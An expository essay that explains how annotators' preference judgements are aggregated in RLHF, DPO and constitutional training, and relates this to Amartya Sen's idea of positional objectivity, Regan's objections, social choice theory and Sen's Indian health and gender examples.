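# Combining annotators' value judgements from different social positions when setting an AI system's values

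## How annotators' judgements become an AI system's values

Developers of AI systems pay people, called annotators, to rate or compare a language model's outputs. They use these judgements to test the model or to train it to produce more of what the annotators preferred. Some of the judgements are about facts, but many are value judgements, meaning judgements that something is good, bad, fair, harmful or acceptable, and annotators often disagree on these. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement that blames immigrants for all our problems, which one group may read as hate speech and another as a valid expression of frustration or political opinion.

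When annotators' judgements conflict, somebody has to turn them into one way of behaving for a model that serves everybody. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that, for decades, researchers who built language datasets assumed a single correct label and discarded disagreement as noise. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that a judgement made from a particular position can be objective, where a position means the circumstances from which a person observes or judges, including social ones such as gender, class or experience. His argument gives a reason to hesitate before discarding disagreement, though he was writing about observation, ethics and social science rather than annotation.

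### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it barely answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, without further training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of this further training that uses annotators' preferences.

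*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The system is old, but its three training stages remain the basic method. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four responses make six pairs, nine make 36) and labelled the higher-ranked response in each pair as preferred. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without any human judging them. An algorithm then adjusted the language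 model so that its scores rose.

The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of response a and r(b) for the score of response b. The chance that an annotator prefers a to b is then

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score does not affect it. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(preferred over rejected), which is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher and large when the rejected response scores higher.

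Suppose 60 per cent of the answers about one pair favour *a*. For that pair alone, the best-fitting lead is about 0.41 points, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The lead would be the same whether every annotator was torn and chose *a* six times in ten, or 60 per cent of annotators were firmly for *a* and 40 per cent firmly against. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the voting-rule researchers Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the method in effect assumes the first case, because it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

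The final stage of training can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in how often the model gives each response. This stage maximises the average score minus a penalty, scaled by a number usually written β, for drifting away from the starting model. If the optimisation worked perfectly, each response's starting probability would be multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. If the starting model gave two responses equally often and one had the lead of 0.41 from above, the trained model would give them in the ratio 60 to 40 when β is 1, matching the annotators' split. When β is 0.1, the ratio would be about 58 to 1, so users would almost never get the response that 40 per cent of the annotators preferred.

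Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the multiplication rule just given backwards. If training turns scores into probabilities in a known way, then the change in a response's probability reveals its score:

r(a) = β log(probability of a in the trained model / probability of a in the starting model) + a constant

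The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. A developer can put these log-ratios into the formula in place of scores and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much simpler implementation and more stable training as its advantages. DPO makes little difference to how disagreement between annotators is handled, because the same pairs go into the same formula.

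With either method, the model is then used by people who never compared any responses. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways it must generalise: from the responses that annotators saw to new ones, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. The InstructGPT researchers reported that their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, that over 96 per cent of the data was in English, and that many of the prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

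### Where disagreement survives and where it disappears

Recruitment can remove disagreement before annotators judge any responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers used a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They also selected partly for agreement with their own labels, which one would expect to favour people who already judge as they do. The agreement rates do not clearly show this effect. The screened contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, while a separate set hired without screening agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Both sets came from the same vendors, so the comparison does not cover people whom those vendors do not reach. Outsiders can seldom check such details for later models. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that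 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022.

The developer's choice of what to record matters as much. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so those labels can't show whether other people would have disagreed. Developers can also lose information about how strongly annotators prefer a response. Lambert describes interfaces where annotators rate how much better one response is on a five- or eight-step scale, which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss for training. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores, which hid how each annotator had scored a response; an update added the individual scores. Data that keep every judgement and link it to the person who gave it are called annotator-level data. Xu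 and colleagues cite a count in which over 30 per cent of the examples in HelpSteer2 and in another dataset, MultiPref, contain disagreement. Developers can learn whether such disagreement follows gender, class or experience only if someone has also recorded those things about the annotators.

The developer then has to combine the conflicting answers. One common method keeps only the majority label, the most common judgement on each item. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. A vote of 51 to 49 is then recorded the same way as a vote of 100 to 0. A developer can instead train on every annotator's answer, which preserves the split in the data, but the trained model may still not reflect it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that even after training on all the annotators' labels, reward models scored the two responses in contested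 pairs about as far apart as in pairs where annotators largely agreed. Any method of combining answers amounts to some kind of voting rule, whether or not the developer chose it as one.

Some of these losses are easier to undo than others. A developer who kept every label can combine the labels differently later, but cannot recover judgements from people they never hired, or find out who the annotators were if they never recorded it.

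### A contested prompt

A small invented example makes the choice between methods easier to see. A hundred annotators, sixty from group A and forty from group B, rank three possible responses, x, y and z, to one contested prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone within a group gives the same ranking.

| Group | Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | x | y | z |
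| B | 40 | y | z | x |

Annotators may rank responses differently even if they all read the instructions correctly, clicked the button they meant to, and would give the same ranking again tomorrow. Someone must then decide which response the model should learn to give.

The InstructGPT paper says that averaging annotators' judgements may not always be right. When a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to annotators who belong to that group. The paper does not specify how much more weight they would get or who would decide.

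### Written principles and AI judges

Developers no longer rely on annotators for every comparison. Much of this change comes from a method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and had a language model apply it in two ways. First, the model criticised and revised its own answers using a principle, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Second, a model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons, and the rest of the RLHF process stayed the same. One attraction is speed, because a developer who changes the objective can rewrite a principle instead of collecting new labels.

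Comparisons by AI models are also cheaper than human ones. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that one by an AI model costs less than a cent. He also describes the growing use of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, often written by one model so that another can grade responses against them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and has trained some of its reasoning models to refer to written policies of this kind.

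Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is not public. Some research favours sending the hard cases to people and leaving the bulk to AI models. People also write prompts and supply the reference answers for tests. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI preference data is consistent but systematically biased. That consistency is a problem for contested prompts, because a judge model that always gives the same answer will show no disagreement even where the public is evenly divided.

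Using principles still leaves open the question of whose judgements count. Someone has to choose the principles, and as Halpern and colleagues observe, a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and someone must still use discretion where the principles conflict. Anthropic has experimented with letting outside groups draw up principles, which gives the choice to other people, whose disagreements must still be settled. Agreeing on a principle's wording does not settle them either. Two people can both accept a rule against hate speech and still disagree over the statement about immigrants, and groups A and B could endorse the same principle and still rank x, y and z as they do now.

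Whether annotators judge responses or principles, developers have to decide how to combine judgements from people in different social positions. There are three main approaches. Developers can pool all the judgements without regard to who gave them. They can keep groups separate, working out what each group prefers before deciding how much each should count. Or they can ask annotators to explain their judgements, or to discuss them with people in other positions, before combining them.

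## Sen's argument that a judgement made from a position can be objective

Many people think that a judgement is more objective the less it relies on the judge's makeup and position in the world. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held this view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), whose title is the best-known name for the ideal. By this standard, an annotator's judgement would be suspect whenever their gender or class had helped to produce it, and a developer would improve the data by averaging out those influences.

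Sen (1992) praised Nagel's analysis in *Objectivity and Position*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, but argued that it misleads in some important respects. He extended the argument in a 1993 article, "Positional Objectivity".

### Views from somewhere

What a person observes depends on her position, which includes where she stands, how good her eyes are and what she already knows. The mass of the moon depends on none of these things, but astronomers had to work it out from observations that particular people made in particular places. Sen concludes that people construct any "view from nowhere" by examining and combining views from particular positions, and he calls the objectivity of such a view trans-positional. If depending on a position made an observation subjective, people would have no objective observations to combine.

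People may also want the view from a position for its own sake. Sen gives the example of someone who says that the moon looks small from where he is, which another person standing there could confirm. Neither the moon's mass nor how big it looked to Neil Armstrong as he stepped onto it contradicts him. The moon is about 3,500 kilometres wide and 384,000 kilometres away, so it takes up about half a degree of the sky as seen from Earth. Its apparent size is as much a fact as its width, but it depends on where the moon is seen from.

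Sen's 1993 article defines a position as any condition that may influence observation and that can apply to different people, so a position need not be a place (quoted in Gilardone and Baujard, 2013, *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*). His examples there include short sight, colour blindness, knowing a particular language, having certain concepts and being able to count. In the lecture he also uses the idea to interpret what people in India report about their own health and about gender inequality.

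### Two marks of subjectivity

To show that depending on a position differs from being subjective, Sen looks up the ordinary meaning of "subjective" in the Oxford English Dictionary and finds two senses. In one, which he calls "mental manufacture", a judgement has its source in the mind. His example is an honest racist who believes that members of some race have terrible defects of character but has never tried to observe whether they do. Observation is relevant to the question, but the racist has relied on his imagination instead.

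In the dictionary's second sense, a judgement is peculiar to one person, which Sen calls "person sensitivity". A judgement shows this when others looking at the same thing from the same position can't see what that person claims to see.

This lets Sen separate two demands that are easy to confuse. Write J(i, p) for the judgement that person i reaches about something from position p (the symbols are not Sen's). The demands are then:

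Personal invariance: J(i, p) = J(k, p) for any two people i and k in the same position p

Positional invariance: J(i, p) = J(i, q) for any two positions p and q

The remark about the moon meets the first demand, personal invariance, but not the second, positional invariance. If Armstrong and an observer on Earth had swapped places, each would have made the other's judgement. A hallucination fails the first demand because another person in the same position would not see it. Sen holds that objectivity always requires personal invariance, and that what one is trying to find out determines whether it also requires positional invariance.

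A judgement is positionally objective if it rests on observation and others in the same specified position could reproduce it. Observation is required because a group of racists could reproduce one another's verdicts on a race that none of them had ever met. If reproducibility were the only test, those verdicts would count as positionally objective.

Sen makes a similar point about degrees of belief with a covered coin. One person tosses a fair coin, looks at it and hides it under a palm. A second person has to decide which bets to accept. It would be silly to follow a hunch and stake, say, ten dollars on heads to win one, because that bet loses $4.50 on average. The sensible odds for the second person are fifty-fifty. This judgement has neither mark of subjectivity, since it rests on evidence about the coin and anyone in the same position should share it. But it would not make sense for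 the first person, who knows how the coin landed.

The coin example also shows that Sen does not treat all positions as equally good. To find out how the coin had landed, the two people would rely on the one who had looked, and Sen says that this person's view would get priority in any assessment across positions. A judgement can therefore be objective from one position and still have lower priority than a judgement from a better one.

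### How finely to describe the position

Sen raises the main difficulty with the test, which is that the result depends on how one describes the position. A terrified man mistakes a stranger's rolled umbrella for a gun. If his position is described as meeting a person with an umbrella in good light, his judgement fails, because other people in that position would see an umbrella. But one could add his deep fear to the description, and then whatever else about him helped to cause the mistake, until anyone who fitted the description would see a gun too.

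Sen accepts that if all observations have causes, a full enough description of those causes will make any observation positionally objective, even one that the observer has made up or that nobody else would share. In the notation above, p becomes so specific that only person i fits it, and personal invariance holds because there is nobody else to disagree. Sen thinks that whether an observation counts as objective should depend on how the position is described, and he connects this to the "reasonable man" of legal argument. A court that asks what a reasonable man would have seen has to decide how much of the defendant's fear to assume he shares.

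But if any judgement can be positionally objective under some description of the position, that status means little by itself, and a lot depends on whether the judgement remains objective under coarser descriptions. Sen imagines a society that reserves certain skilled jobs wholly or partly for men. People who live there may be more likely to believe that women are worse at those jobs. One such believer's view is positionally objective if his position is described in great detail, including his education, his social conditioning and his liking for conformity. It is not objective from the position of simply living in the society, because a person can live there and hold the contrary view.

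Sen objects here that living in the society does not force anyone to hold the belief, so people who live there can criticise it without taking an outsider's standpoint. His objection does not depend on evidence from other countries, or even on the belief being false.

This answer makes the test stricter than its usual wording suggests. The belief fails because other members of such a society need not share it, even though many can and do reproduce it. A judgement is objective from a position, in any interesting sense, only if being in that position and looking carefully leads people to it, as standing on Earth leads people to see the moon as small. Sen does not say in the lecture how much dissent would stop a judgement from being objective.

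Sen also gives no rule for choosing the description. Gilardone and Baujard quote a later definition, from 2009, in which he limits positions to general and "particularly non-mental" conditions. This would exclude the frightened man's terror. But "particularly" leaves room for exceptions, and the 1993 examples include having certain concepts, which is hard to call non-mental. In a note, Gilardone and Baujard warn that the definition risks being trivial or circular. If a position is whatever influences a judgement, then position explains the judgement by definition.

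### From observation to value judgement

The examples of the moon, the coin and the umbrella all concern what people see or believe. The belief about women's skills is also about a matter of fact, although contempt may come with it. So Sen could be right about all these examples without showing anything about judgements of good and bad.

Sen argues separately for positional value judgements, using a dispute about consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Critics such as the philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that consequentialists can't explain why committing a murder is worse than failing to prevent one. In both cases one person kills another. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a consequentialist seems bound to say that committing the murder is no worse than failing to prevent it, which few people believe. The problem is harder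 when someone could prevent several murders by committing one.

Sen replies that the critics have assumed that everyone must evaluate the outcome from no particular position. Suppose A has committed a murder, B has not, and the two share the same ethical values. Sen sees no reason why they must regard the resulting state of affairs as bad in exactly the same way, since it includes a killing that A committed. When Macbeth observes that Duncan is in his grave, he has reason to view that fact differently from people who did not put him there. Likewise, Lady Macbeth has reason to ask whether her hands will ever be clean, and Othello is not free to see Desdemona strangled in her bed as others can.

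If this is right, a consequentialist can say that the murderer acted worse because the outcome is worse from the murderer's position. Sen concludes only that it would be arbitrary to rule out a special responsibility for one's own acts when evaluating states of affairs that include them. This allows for value judgements that depend on position, but it does not prove any particular one correct.

The value judgement also has to meet some version of the reproducibility test, or it would be no more objective than a mood. Sen's earlier Dewey Lectures, *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), used a requirement he called authorship invariance, which is roughly that the value of an outcome from a given position should not change with the person evaluating it. Sen held that moral valuation can depend on position and still be consistent with objective moral values, because position relativity can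 be combined with authorship invariance. On this account, Macbeth's horror is objective if anyone who had murdered his king and guest would have the same reason for it. An onlooker can also apply the test, since she can see that Macbeth has reason to feel guilty without feeling guilty herself.

The idea would help with a puzzle from Thomas (1997), *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, about whether two people could face the same situation, agree about the values in it, and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. Thomas says that the first response must be no, because a person's reasons for acting cannot be separated from the values she finds in the situation. But if the value of an outcome varies with a person's part in it, two people can have different reasons while agreeing about how much the outcome matters to each of them.

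### Regan's objections

Sen first tried out the idea in a 1982 paper, "Rights and Agency", where he compared moral evaluation with looking at a mountain. Monnet (2007) explains the comparison in *La théorie des « capabilités » d'Amartya Sen face au problème du relativisme*. If one person says that Mount Everest is beautiful and another says that it is not, they contradict each other. But if each adds "from here", they may both be right, since they may be standing in different places.

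The legal scholar Donald Regan (1983) replied in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, accepting what Sen said about Everest but denying that it carries over to morality. He imagines that Jones's son Tommy has broken his leg. Jones says that this is terrible. Smith, who is not related to Tommy, says that it is a shame but not as bad as Jones makes out. Regan asks whether both can be right. With Everest, different patterns of light reach the two observers before either makes a judgement, and this explains why their judgements differ. Jones and Smith are looking at the same broken leg, and Regan finds no "moral light" that reaches them differently. He can understand the claim that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, but he thinks this is different from the claim that the leg is worse from Jones's position.

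Regan then asks what would follow if value from a position did exist. Jones can truly say both that the broken leg is terrible from the position of Tommy's father and that it is not so bad from the position of a stranger. He might act on the first judgement because that position is his own. This would be a good reason if "my point of view" meant my best estimate of the truth, but here it means only one of several positions with equal standing. Regan thinks that a consequentialist therefore has to explain why Jones should give his own position special weight. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than his arguments against two other readings of Sen, on which goodness from a position either conflicts with the judgements of rightness it should explain or adds nothing to them.

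One of his practical objections is about advice. Suppose each father morally ought to favour his own child, and Jones asks Smith whether to help Jones's child, Tommy, or Smith's child. Jones ought to help Tommy. But the best outcome from Smith's position is that Jones helps Smith's child, so Smith ought to give Jones advice that Smith knows is wrong for Jones.

The fathers can also end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose each can give his own child a benefit worth 2 or the other's child a benefit worth 3, and each counts benefits to his own child double. Each does better by favouring his own child, whatever the other father does, because 2 × 2 is more than 3. If both do so, each child gets 2, and each father scores the result as 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. If both helped the other's child instead, each child would get 3, and each father would score the result as 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

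Regan concedes that none of this makes Sen's theory incoherent. He also defends it against the charge that it treats like cases differently. "Help Tommy" is a different instruction from "help Smith's son", but both fathers can follow the instruction to help their own child. This defence works only when something about people's positions explains why they should value different things. Regan gives the example of an arbitrary theory on which Jones should value wilderness and Smith should value activities that use a lot of energy, though nothing about either man accounts for the difference.

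Sen wrote in 1982 that the issue is not a failure to imagine other positions, since one position in the situation is peculiarly one's own. Macbeth can imagine how Duncan's death looks to an innocent man, but imagining it does not make him innocent. In his 1983 reply, which Gilardone and Baujard quote, Sen said that a person "is not free to choose the position" from which to evaluate. This is a fair answer to why Jones should act as a father. It helps less with the missing moral light, because it does not explain how a person's position changes the value of what they are looking at.

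### How far the step to values succeeds

The case for positional observation is strong because people can independently explain why observations differ between positions. Someone who knows the moon's width and distance can predict how big it will look from a place where nobody has ever stood. In Sen's moral cases, the closest equivalent to these measurements is the person's role. Anyone can check that A did the killing, or that Jones is Tommy's father. But deriving a difference in value from such a fact also requires a moral principle, such as that people bear special responsibility for what they do. Someone who accepts that principle can work out how A and B should each judge the murder, but anyone who rejects it has no reason to think the two judgements should differ.

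Sen gives A and B the same ethical values, so his argument explains how people who share values can still judge an outcome differently because they played different parts in it. It does not show that two people who disagree because their values differ are both being objective. It therefore doesn't cover Regan's example of wilderness and energy, unless something in the two men's circumstances gives them reason to value different things. Sen's main ethical examples are also about people judging their own acts. Extending the argument to the people acted upon seems reasonable, since anyone can also check whether someone was the target of an act, but the extension needs a principle of its own.

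Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step because they think nobody can be objective about values. The philosopher Hilary Putnam reports that even defenders of a sharp division between facts and values now concede that the old arguments for it were bad, and increasingly defend it on metaphysical grounds. Williams, for example, rejected the old arguments but still kept a sharp division between science and ethics. If Putnam is right, nobody can dismiss positional value judgements just because they are about values. Regan's request for an explanation would still be unanswered.

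Monnet reports that Sen's 1993 article answers the objection that, if belonging to a culture is a position, every culture's values are objective for its members. Sen replies that cultural relativists group people far too coarsely. A government and its critics at home may belong to the same culture. Monnet gives the example of Iran, where neither the regime nor its internal opponents can claim to represent "the Iranian position". Members of the society that reserves jobs for men can likewise reject the prevailing belief without leaving that society.

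Monnet finds this answer incomplete because Sen moves the discussion from cultures to finer positions without saying whether values themselves are objective, and he leaves the notion of a position abstract. Monnet has a point, though Sen's argument does block the crude relativist inference from "most people here think so" to "it is objective here". It helps much less when people in two carefully described positions have both looked closely and still value the same thing differently. For those cases Sen relies on an assessment across positions, which he grants may not be found.

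### What the test would ask of an annotator

Applying Sen's test to annotators' judgements goes beyond anything he claimed. Suppose a woman asks a language model how to become an electrician, and the reply suggests she might be happier in the firm's office. An annotator who has worked in the building trades marks the reply down. She might mean either "this reply demeans people like me" or "the model should not say this".

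The test fits the claim about being demeaned fairly well, because the claim concerns a particular piece of text and names a position, even if "people like me" needs spelling out. A developer could define the position as being a woman who has worked in the building trades, and should settle on this description before looking at the judgements. The next step would be to ask whether other women in that position, reading the same reply carefully, also find it demeaning, and what in the reply leads them to think so. If hardly any of them do, the judgement may be peculiar to this annotator. Saving it by redescribing her position as that of a tradeswoman who had a bad week with her foreman would repeat the mistake of adding the frightened man's fear to his position.

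"Demeans" is an evaluative word, so the claim also relies on the shared value that it is bad to treat people as less capable than they are. Someone who accepts that value but has never worked on a building site may still miss what the reply implies. Sen counts knowing a language or having a concept as part of a position, and some of what annotators notice depends on such knowledge. A person who recognises a coded insult is like the person who has seen the coin, and people who don't recognise it have reason to take her word over their own impression.

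The claim about what the model should say is harder to fit into Sen's account, because it concerns how one system should answer everybody, including a novelist who wants dialogue for a sexist foreman. Tradeswomen who all agree that a line is demeaning could disagree about whether a model should write it for the novelist. Their work in the trades helps them see what the line does to women there, but gives them no special insight into the novelist's needs or how to weigh those needs against the harm.

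Regan's question about Jones applies here. Even if a reply really is worse from one position, we still need a reason for a model that serves people in many positions to act on a judgement from that position. An annotator who only reports what would be best from her own position is a little like Smith advising Jones.

Most comparison tasks record only a preference, so they do not distinguish the two claims. Baujard and Gilardone (2016) distinguish the positional views that matter to Sen from individual preferences, partly because positional views, unlike preferences, are linked to objectivity. Extending their distinction to annotation would mean that a click is evidence of a positional view only if the developer also knows which position the annotator judged from and what she was responding to.

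The developer has to measure how often annotators who share a recorded characteristic agree. In the invented example of responses x, y and z, all forty annotators in group B put y first. That would meet the requirement that others in the same position can reproduce the judgement, if being in group B is the right description of their position. The developer would still need to find out whether the forty had noticed something in the responses or had all started with the same assumption.

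## How judgements from several positions can be combined, and when a position misleads

People who share a position can agree and all be wrong. From Earth the sun and the moon look about the same size, because the sun is roughly 400 times wider and 400 times farther away. People who know no optics may all conclude that the two really are the same size. In his 1993 article Sen called such a belief, which is positionally objective but false, an objective illusion. Baujard and Gilardone, in *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice*, trace the phrase to Marxist thought, though Sen applies it to any position, not only to social class.

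Agreement among people in the same position therefore can't show whether a view is correct. To find out, someone has to compare the view with those from other positions and combine them into a trans-positional view.

### Combining views that differ

Sen calls this work "discriminating aggregation". He compares it with social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' judgements into a joint one, with positions taking the place of voters. But whoever combines the views also has to discriminate between them, so the view of someone who has seen the coin counts for more than the view of someone who hasn't.

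Sen offers some criteria for combining views from different positions, but no procedure. A view may get priority if it helps to tie the others together. The astronomer's account of the sun and moon does this, because anyone who knows the size and distance of both can work out how they will look from Earth or from a spacecraft near the moon. Someone who thinks they are the same size can't explain why they look so different from the spacecraft. Sen, citing Nagel, also suggests that people are being subjective when they cling to a view from a personal standpoint even though it is less accessible to others and fits badly with other knowledge. He rules out arbitrarily choosing one position to decide everything.

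These criteria will not always produce an answer. Sen says an appropriate combined view may not exist, or may be ambiguous if it does. A famous theorem in social choice theory, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, also gives reason to expect difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow proved that no method can turn the preferences of two or more people over three or more options into a collective preference while satisfying five conditions that all seem plausible, including that no single person dictates the result.

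Majority voting shows how a method can fail. Suppose that a farmer, a shopkeeper and a nurse rank three sites for a village clinic.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer | market | school | riverside |
| Shopkeeper | school | riverside | market |
| Nurse | riverside | market | school |

Two of the three prefer the market to the school, two prefer the school to the riverside, and two prefer the riverside to the market. Whichever site they pick, a majority would rather have a different one.

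Now suppose the farmer put the riverside last because it floods every spring, which the other two didn't know. Once he tells them, they both move it to the bottom of their rankings. The market then beats the riverside three to nil and the school two to one. The shopkeeper still prefers the school, but the vote no longer goes round in a circle. Nobody could have learned about the floods from the original rankings. This fits the lesson Sen drew from Arrow's theorem, that rankings alone carry too little information for satisfactory social choices. If all three had known about the floods and disagreed about whom the clinic should serve, the farmer would have had nothing to tell them, and there might have been no combined view to find.

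Baujard and Gilardone's distinction between preferences and positional views rests on a similar contrast. Standard social choice theory takes a person's preferences as given, however she formed them. A positional view comes with an account of the conditions in which she formed it, so other people can understand why she holds it, and she may revise it when she learns what they can see. It also need not be about her own welfare. The farmer might favour the site farthest from his farm because he thinks schoolchildren need the clinic most. Gilardone and Baujard describe this as a move from a static model, in which someone adds up preferences, to a dynamic one, in which people form their judgements partly through contact with each other.

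Gilardone and Baujard admit that this is a reconstruction. Sen uses the phrase "positional views" only once in his 2009 book, *The Idea of Justice*, and never precisely defines the "public reasoning" through which he expects people to improve their views. They think his theory still lacks an account of communication. People in very different circumstances would need some way to explain to one another the position each is speaking from.

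### Negotiators and spectators

Sen contrasts two of the ways moral philosophers have proposed to reach a fair view when people occupy different positions. In one, the participants look for terms they could all accept. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or place in society. Thomas Scanlon uses no veil and asks which general rules nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

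Adam Smith took the other approach in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He asked what an "impartial spectator" would decide, a sympathetic outsider who considers every position but is not a party to the dispute. This spectator tries to find the correct view, whereas Rawls and Scanlon want a fair settlement between insiders.

A settlement has moral force because the people who must live with it have agreed to it, whereas nobody has agreed to the spectator's verdict. But an agreement needs a fixed group of people to make it, and some decisions affect who those people will be. A government's population policy, for instance, helps determine who is born, and nobody can negotiate with people whose existence depends on the outcome. A spectator can still compare the outcomes. Sen did not choose between the two approaches in the 1992 lecture.

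Sen later favoured Smith's impartial spectator over Rawls's veil of ignorance. Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, explains that Sen criticises Rawls for "closed impartiality", because only members of the society take part. They may neglect outsiders who will bear some of the consequences, and may never examine a prejudice they all share. The veil stops a person from favouring her own class, but it does not give her ideas that nobody in her society has had. Smith's spectator can look at local values from a distance.

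The contrast with Rawls may be less sharp than Sen makes it. Dumitru mentions Jean Hampton's argument that people behind the veil of ignorance are indistinguishable from one another, so their deliberation is one person's reasoning. If she is right, there is nobody to bargain with, and Rawls's chooser starts to resemble a spectator who considers only one society.

Smith's approach also leaves open who should play the spectator. A colonial official could easily think of himself as a sympathetic outsider. Smith wanted people to judge themselves as well, and called the spectator in a person's conscience "the man within". Bréban and Gilardone (2019), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, argue that Sen's account of public reasoning lacks this element. Whoever plays the spectator has to interpret what people in other positions report, and Sen's examples from India show how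 easily an outsider could misinterpret it.

### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

A doctor can't tell a patient that she has a headache if the patient feels no pain. Pain, nausea and dizziness are part of being ill, so Sen thinks it is hard to avoid giving priority to what the patient perceives. But people can have other conditions without knowing it, and whether they find out depends partly on their education and how often they see a doctor.

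In 1992 the state of Kerala had the highest life expectancy in India, at more than 70 years against a national average of 57. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. In Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, people reported very little illness but died at extremely high rates. The public health researchers Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen extended the comparison to the United States, where people reported most of the same illnesses even more often than Keralans did. Anyone who relied only on these reports would conclude that Americans were the least healthy and people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh the healthiest, with Keralans in between.

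Sen attributes the pattern to Kerala's much higher literacy and extensive public health services, which made people better able to recognise an illness and more willing to do something about it. Regular medical care reduces illness but also makes people more aware of the illness they have, so it can lower the true rate while raising the reported rate. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 people in one district are ill and 80 per cent of them realise it, so 16 report an illness. In a second district, 40 of every 100 are ill but only a quarter of them realise it, so only 10 report an illness even though illness is twice as common there.

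Awareness may not explain the whole difference, because Keralans may also have had more illness to report. A population that lives longer has more old people, and patients whom doctors keep alive can go on reporting a disease that would have killed them elsewhere. Sen does not separate these effects in the lecture. They make Kerala's figures harder to interpret, but they do not support the idea that Bihar was healthy, since so many people there were dying.

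Sen still wants people to take the reports into account. A health department that sees few reports of illness alongside many deaths has reason to suspect that people are failing to recognise diseases or cannot get to a doctor, which it could not learn from the death rate alone.

### Rural women's reports of equality

Researchers who surveyed women in rural India about gender inequality typically found no strong sense of unfairness. Some commentators took this as proof that there was no real inequality. Some even suggested that raising the question planted an alien idea in a harmonious way of life.

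Sen compares the women's answers with other evidence. Women in rural India did systematically worse than men in mortality, literacy and nutrition-related diseases. Across India, after the first months of life, females died at higher rates than males up to the age of about 35 or 40. Yet women typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. In a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, many widowers complained of being in "indifferent health", while widows hardly ever did.

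Sen's explanation starts with the family, whose members share some interests but have conflicting ones over, for example, who does the chores and who gets the benefits. Bargaining openly over these would seem aberrant, so they follow conventions and come to see the result as fair. This belief helps the family live together, but it also makes the inequality hard to identify and so helps preserve it. Women also used hospitals less than men, even in major cities, which left them more vulnerable to disease and less likely to report it.

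Sen treats the women's lack of any sense of deprivation as he treats the belief about women's skills. He considers this lack positionally objective only if their position is described in great detail, and not from the general position of being a rural Indian woman. He also denies that their perceptions are purely subjective, because personal whims would not produce such a regular pattern.

If a government counted the women's answers as votes on whether inequality existed, it would conclude that there was none, whatever the mortality figures showed. If it ignored the answers, it would miss part of the reason women stayed away from hospitals, and might not understand why a new right to equal treatment brought few complaints. The government has to treat the answers as evidence and work out what would lead people in this position to give them. It also needs evidence that does not depend on what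 the women believe.

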